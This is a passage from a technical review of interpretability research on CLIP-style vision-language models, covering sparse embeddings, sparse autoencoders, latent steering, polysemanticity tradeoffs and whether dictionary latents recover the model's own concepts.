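Autoencoders and DUNE add units to a description of a model without widening the model itself. There is less evidence about wider models. Dreyer and colleagues observe that wider and more accurate image classifiers tend to have more specialized units, but the models they compared also differ in other ways.

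Training can make units more specialized even when width stays the same. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50. The less trained version used a mop-like concept to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. The more extensively trained version had learned a concept specific to the breed.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) came closest to an experiment on CLIP's own training. Like Wang and colleagues, they added a ReLU after the final linear map, but they also greatly increased the number of coordinates. They kept CLIP's contrastive loss and needed no decoder or reconstruction target.

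To test the two changes separately, they trained small ViT-B/32 models on 15 million image-caption pairs:

| | 512 coordinates | Many more coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Without ReLU | Ordinary CLIP, with every coordinate active | No gain in accuracy, and every coordinate still active |
| With ReLU | Lower accuracy than ordinary CLIP | Accuracy rises with width, and the number of active coordinates levels off |

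The results with a ReLU are indirect evidence of crowding. A ReLU removes negative values, and without them perpendicular concepts cannot share a coordinate. Under this constraint, CLIP lost accuracy with 512 coordinates and regained it with more. Wang and colleagues saw no such loss when they added a ReLU to SimCLR, but their datasets had at most 100 categories.

Without a ReLU, each extra coordinate is another weighted sum of the same encoder outputs. ViT-B/32 has 768 of these outputs, so its image embeddings cannot fill more than 768 dimensions, however many coordinates are added. The results without a ReLU are therefore weaker evidence about width than they seem. To test extra room without a sparsity constraint, researchers would have to widen the encoder too. The experiment also measured only accuracy and the number of active coordinates, not whether each coordinate had a coherent meaning.

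Qin and colleagues then trained two full-sized ViT-L/14 models on 2.2 billion pairs, with 55,296 coordinates each. A typical input still activated a few hundred coordinates, 0.66 percent of the total in one model and 0.47 percent in the other. The researchers controlled sparsity through the minimum temperature allowed in the loss, which they set to 0.02 for one model and 0.025 for the other, compared with OpenAI's 0.01. The higher minimum gave the sparser model, but they do not have a full explanation for why.

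The two sparse models averaged 75.6 and 75.1 percent accuracy over six classification benchmarks, close to the 75.1 percent of a dense model, meaning one with an ordinary embedding. The sparse models did slightly worse on ImageNet and clearly worse at matching pictures with captions. Given a caption, the dense model ranked the right picture first 45.5 percent of the time, and the sparse models did so 43.7 and 41.8 percent of the time. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

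The wider final layer also gave the sparse models' image encoder 14 percent more parameters. Qin and colleagues say the extra parameters, rather than sparsity, may explain some of the accuracy gains.

### Are the sparse coordinates less mixed?

On ImageNet, the sparser model's coordinates averaged a Clarity of 0.559, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. On a sample of web images, the figures were 0.557 and 0.422. Two published autoencoders for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521 on ImageNet. The images that activate a coordinate are therefore more alike than random images, but not by much.

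The margin may be small partly because Qin and colleagues calculated Clarity differently. Dreyer and colleagues used only the images that activated a unit most strongly, while Qin and colleagues included every image with an activation above 0.001 and weighted them equally. Coordinates that were active at all responded on average to about 0.7 percent of ImageNet, as many images as seven categories contain. A coordinate that responded strongly only to roses could still score poorly because of faint responses to other things. A coordinate activated by just two nearly identical images could score close to 1.

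The study reports no Clarity score for dense CLIP, so it does not show how much the new training reduced mixing. Such a score would not be very informative at this threshold, because an ordinary coordinate is active for so many images. A better comparison would score only the images that activate each unit most strongly, both in each model and in random rotations of the dense embedding.

Individual coordinates give more direct examples of mixing that faded during training. Early on, one coordinate responded to red fruits and various creatures. It later narrowed to rose hips, the fruit of wild roses, and ended up responding mainly to a wild rose called the dog rose, while still responding to its hips. The final combination has an obvious shared meaning, unlike the early one.

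Other coordinates switched concepts. One went from representing goatees to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham, while another coordinate came to represent Gosling. Early assignments in CLIP's output can therefore change, unlike most of those in the toy network behind the accident account. Qin and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Some mixing remained even with 55,296 coordinates. One coordinate that initially responded to eye makeup came to respond to the word "conjunctivitis" but still responded to some pictures of eye makeup. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble telling makeup from inflamed eyes. More room would not help with that kind of mixing, because the model would first have to learn the difference.

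Sparse CLIP also leaves the inside of the encoder as narrow as before. All 55,296 coordinates are computed from a vector of 768 numbers, which may still hold overlapping features that the ReLU separates much as an autoencoder would. Qin and colleagues did not test whether the neurons that produce this vector, which correspond to the neuron for boats and cars, became less mixed.

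## Do sparse dictionaries recover the model's own concepts?

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to CLIP after CLIP's training is over, so its latents may not match anything CLIP uses. Suppose a CLIP unit responds to both ships and cars, and an autoencoder replaces it with two latents, one for ships and one for cars. If CLIP has separate ship and car features, the latents are evidence about how it stores them, and counting such features could show whether they outnumber the dimensions. If the two latents are only a convenient way to rebuild the activations, they provide little evidence about superposition.

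Clean units don't require a larger dictionary either. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) learned a rotation of the embedding that packs most of each image's information into a few coordinates without adding dimensions. In a user study with CoCa, another vision-language model, participants preferred the rotation's lists of concepts to those from a Matryoshka autoencoder. This fits the contrastive-loss account. But the method names each coordinate after the closest word, so a coordinate that mixes two concepts still gets a single name.

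### Changing a latent and watching the output

Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for studies that change it and measure what the model then does.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) steered ViT-B/32 using dictionaries of 49,152 latents, 64 times the width of the layer. They set one latent to a high value at every position in the picture and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is about $1/n$ when the latent spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words. They counted a latent as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

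In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of latents were typically steerable. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested (11 percent) were steerable, and about 100 of those sent all the probability to one concept. One latent pushed every picture toward "dragon", and another spread its effect over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

However, a similar share of the layer's original entries were steerable. The latents covered more words in total, with a quarter of them reaching about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the original entries. But that is about 12,000 latents against only 192 entries, so the original entries reached more words per unit. The score also doesn't measure whether the words a latent promotes are related in meaning. A latent that sent half the probability to "ship" and half to "violin" would score 0.5 and pass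 easily, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a steerable latent can be polysemantic.

Their more convincing experiments predicted an effect in advance. CLIP often misclassifies a picture if someone writes the name of another object on it. Joseph and colleagues found 495 latents associated with such writing and switched them off. Accuracy on three sets of these pictures rose from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent and from 54 to 79 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. They also switched off latents for blond hair, which CLIP can mistake for a sign of gender. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of faces rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, and switching off original entries chosen in the same way did not help. (The reported percentages fit a group of 180 pictures, so the gain is probably six pictures.)

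These results show that the latents jointly capture information that affects CLIP's output, but they are weaker evidence that any single latent matches one of CLIP's own features. If 495 directions together cover the part of the space that represents writing, removing them should have the same effect even if none of them matches such a feature.

Two other studies found practical uses for the latents. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering ViT-L/14 with latents improved its classification accuracy on all three datasets tested. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet while penalizing it for activating latents that had previously been inactive for the same picture. The model matched or exceeded the best earlier methods on unfamiliar kinds of images. But a plain penalty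 on any change to the embedding, with no dictionary, recovered most of the gain in robustness, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on having found the right concepts.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

An autoencoder can mix concepts that the model keeps apart. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why by treating the latents as a compressed message from which someone must rebuild the activation vector. They describe a dictionary of $m$ latents by three numbers:

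$$R = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2, \qquad P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the average reconstruction error. The polysemanticity $P$ is a sum over latents that compares each latent's direction $d_i$ with the true concept directions $v_\ell$. A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum. One that points midway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it adds 1/2. Computing $P$ requires the true directions, which researchers can set in a simulation but don't know in CLIP.

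The training objective penalizes rate and distortion but not polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion at a given rate. This follows from the definitions, since a stricter limit can only rule out dictionaries. Whether it actually raises the rate or distortion depends on which concepts appear together.

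To calculate the cost, the analysis makes strong assumptions. Concept directions are perpendicular, each concept is either absent or present at full strength, the autoencoder has no added constants, and each latent writes one concept or a sum of whole concepts. The reconstruction error for a picture is then the number of concepts the autoencoder leaves out plus the number it wrongly adds. If every latent is clean and fires only for a concept that is present, each active latent removes exactly one error. This gives

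$$R + D = \text{average number of concepts per picture}$$

A dictionary with mixed latents can do better, because one active latent can account for two concepts.

### Two concepts and one active latent

Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 60 show a cake with candles, 15 only a cake, 10 only candles and 15 neither. The autoencoder may activate one latent per picture. Three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

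| Latents | Errors in 100 pictures | Distortion | Rate | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake; candles | 60 (one concept missing whenever both appear) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cake with candles; cake | 10 (candles missing when they appear alone) | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cake with candles; cake; candles | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The merged latent cuts the error from 0.60 to 0.10 and lowers the rate. The model's own directions for cake and candles are perpendicular here, so the mixing comes entirely from the autoencoder. Adding a third latent does not remove the merged latent, which still describes 60 pictures best. Separate latents for cake and candles can match the merged dictionary only if both are allowed to be active at once, which raises the average rate to 1.45.

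With two latents, merging is worthwhile when

$$p_{\text{both}} > p_{\text{candles only}}$$

or in other words, when more than half of the pictures with candles also show a cake. This condition concerns how often the concepts appear together, which is not the same as correlation. Mencattini and colleagues refer to a numerical example of the difference that their appendix does not include, but one is easy to construct. If cakes and candles each appear independently in 80 percent of pictures, their correlation is zero, yet they appear together in 64 percent and candles appear alone in only 16 percent. Merging wins. If each appears in 1 percent of pictures and both appear in 0.4 percent, they occur together 40 times as often as chance predicts, but candles appear alone in 0.6 percent, so merging loses.

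For concepts found in fewer than half of all pictures, this condition can hold only if they are positively associated. The effect of joint probability is clearer when a dictionary has spare latents. If only one latent can be active at a time, the gain from adding a merged latent to two clean ones equals the probability that both concepts appear together. Two independent concepts that each appear in 20 percent of pictures appear together in 4 percent, so a latent for that pair reduces error ten times as much as one for the strongly associated pair, which appears in 0.4 percent.

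Autoencoders for CLIP usually allow 20 or more active latents, so the pressure to merge concepts is weaker than in this example. It returns when a picture contains more concepts than the limit on active latents. Mencattini and colleagues found the same tradeoff in simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, without assuming perpendicular directions. Stricter limits on polysemanticity led to higher distortion, a higher rate or both.

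Given this result, a latent that mixes two concepts does not show that CLIP mixes them. A latent that seems to represent one concept may also combine several that one name, such as "birthday", can cover. This merging resembles the merging in the data account, but it comes from a shortage of active latents rather than dimensions, so it can happen even when the model has spare dimensions.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

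Researchers have named three related ways that sparse dictionaries fail to recover a model's concepts. In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among several latents, such as separate latents for different breeds instead of one for dogs. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one, so that a "dog" latent does not activate on poodles because the "poodle" latent already includes the dog direction. In feature hedging, a dictionary with too few latents blends concepts that appear together, because this reduces reconstruction error more than leaving one of them out.

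Earlier work linked splitting to wide dictionaries. Mencattini and colleagues show that it can also occur in narrow ones. There, they use "splitting" to describe a dictionary like the second in the table, which has a merged latent and a separate latent for one of its parts. Because splitting inflates the number of latents and hedging reduces it, that number is a poor estimate of the number of features. A dictionary with more active latents than CLIP has dimensions would therefore not by itself prove superposition.

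### Dictionaries that barely learn

Standard scores may not detect such failures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on two language models while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each latent's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If good scores require finding the model's features, this restriction should do serious harm. It made little difference:

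| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted latents were not completely random. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. That is a substantial match in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The result shows that the tests hardly distinguish a rough match from an exact one. It applies to CLIP only by analogy, but the studies of CLIP rely on similar evidence, such as coherent top images and successful edits.

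Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for every input, recovered 43 percent.

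When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features per input, recovered three features out of 3,200. Several of the main studies of CLIP use BatchTopK, including the one that produced the MonoSemanticity scores.

Mencattini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about existing scores using a different test. Under their theory, a dictionary with both a lower rate and lower distortion than another should tend to be more polysemantic. They compared pairs of published autoencoders for the language model Gemma and found that automated interpretability ranked 89 percent of the pairs the other way, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the theory describes the best possible dictionary at each budget, and a poorly trained autoencoder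 can have a higher rate, higher distortion and more polysemanticity than a better one, so a good score can fail this test.

### Which latents recur?

The latents that account for most of the activation are more consistent across training runs. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five BatchTopK autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. When they matched each dictionary's 4,096 latents to their closest counterparts in another run, the average similarity between partners was only 0.16. But 512 latents accounted for about 99 percent of the total activation, and the similarity for those was 0.92. The latents that changed from run to run were rarely active, although some had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts.

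The common latents recur across runs, so they are not accidents of the autoencoder's starting weights. They could still merge separate concepts, because a latent for cakes with candles would lower the reconstruction error in every run. The common latents also remained when Papadimitriou and colleagues changed the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5, but all the data came from one dataset, COCO, so the concepts appeared together about as often as before. Changing how often concepts appear together would test more directly whether a latent reflects the model or the autoencoder's training data.

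### Separate latents for images and text

Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the joint image-text spaces of CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2, which learns by predicting images and text piece by piece. In each model, most latents were active almost entirely for images or almost entirely for text, which is surprising because the models are meant to connect the two.

To find connections between such latents, they defined a Bridge Score for each pair:

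$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is high when latent $i$ is active for an image and latent $j$ is active for its caption, and the second is high when their directions are similar. For example, an image latent for surfboards had bridges to a group of text latents for related descriptions. The score does not correct for how common each latent is, so two very active latents can score highly partly by chance. If two latents have nearly the same direction and respond to the same content, the simplest explanation may be that the autoencoder has split one of the model's features in two.

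Papadimitriou and colleagues explain how a latent could respond only to images or only to text. Many latents' directions are almost perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, but a small difference can still decide which latents pass the autoencoder's cutoff. Suppose a dog adds 0.5 to the reading of a "dog" latent, and the modality gap adds 0.15 for images and subtracts 0.15 for text. The reading is then 0.65 for a photograph of a dog and 0.35 for its caption. With a cutoff of 0.5, the latent responds only to photographs, although the dog contributes most of its reading in both cases.

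Training an autoencoder differently can reduce the split. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, gave images and text separate constants, which can absorb the average gap between them, and added a penalty for each matching pair:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\big(z_i^{\text{image}}\big)^2+\big(z_i^{\text{text}}\big)^2}$$

If an image and its caption each activate a different latent at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they both activate the same latent at that strength, it is about 1.41. Using this penalty and randomly hiding some latents during training produced more latents that responded to both images and text, and fewer that never responded.

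They also prove that if a fully split dictionary can reconstruct a set of well-matched pairs, another dictionary exists in which each image shares latents with its caption. But the proof allows one extra latent for every pair, so a million pairs could require a million more latents. The proof therefore shows that a complete split is avoidable, but not that a dictionary of reasonable size can have shared concepts. The training results are more informative, although the penalty encourages shared latents even if CLIP has no shared features.

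*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui et al., 2025) classifies most CLIP features as shared between images and text, which seems to contradict the finding of a split. But it counts a feature as shared if its balance between the two is within one standard deviation of the average. If these balances were normally distributed, about 68 percent of features would meet this test whatever the average was.

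The experiments do suggest that the division between image-dominant and text-dominant latents has some effect. For photographs, removing image-dominant latents lowered the probability of the original gender label from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing random latents lowered it to 0.815. For text, removing text-dominant latents lowered the probability from 0.709 to 0.639, while removing image-dominant latents had no effect.

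Most of Sparse CLIP's coordinates respond to both images and text, which Qin and colleagues attribute to training with a loss that compares the two. The coordinates are constrained to be non-negative, and one that is zero for all text adds nothing to the dot product of any image and caption, so it cannot help to match them. Training an autoencoder instead favors coordinates that respond to only images or only text, because it must also reconstruct whatever distinguishes the two.

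The split therefore seems to come partly from the model and partly from the method. The modality gap is a real property of CLIP's embeddings, and any accurate reconstruction has to include it. Because of the cutoff, a small difference in a latent's reading then determines whether it is active or silent. Results from Sparse CLIP can't settle what ordinary CLIP contains, because it is a different model. But if autoencoders often give one concept separate image and text latents, counting latents overstates how many concepts CLIP has to fit into its space.

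### Latents that respond to the whole scene

A latent can also be hard to interpret because it draws on parts of the picture beyond the place where it is active. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, use the term "information scope" for how much of the picture a latent draws on. They cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared where a latent was active in the area common to both crops. A latent that tracks local detail, such as fur, should stay on the same detail, while one that depends on the wider scene may move even though the shared patches are identical. Their Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the activity moves, averaged over the five pictures that activate the latent most.

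Most latents stayed in place, but 15 to 32 percent, depending on the CLIP model, moved enough to count as global. These were active mainly on "outlier tokens", a few patch vectors that are unusually long. Such patches are often in plain backgrounds, and earlier research suggests that vision transformers use them to store information about the whole image. Someone who labels a global latent by the patch it highlights may therefore see only sky or a blank wall. In the examples Ro and colleagues show, the top images for global latents also tend to have less in common, so some of these latents could be mistaken for polysemantic ones even though they track a property of the scene.

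Ro and colleagues then removed each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. Segmentation, in the last three columns, means labeling every pixel with the object it belongs to, and its scores measure overlap with the correct labels:

| CLIP model | Classification: original | Global removed | Local removed | Segmentation: original | Global removed | Local removed |
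|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Removing local latents badly damaged segmentation in all three models, as one would expect if they carry local detail. Some of the damage may be due to the number of latents removed, since there were two to six times as many local latents as global ones. The classification results were less clear, and in the model that takes larger images, removing either group improved accuracy. These scores measure how easily a new linear classifier can use the remaining information, not whether CLIP's own output depends on either group.
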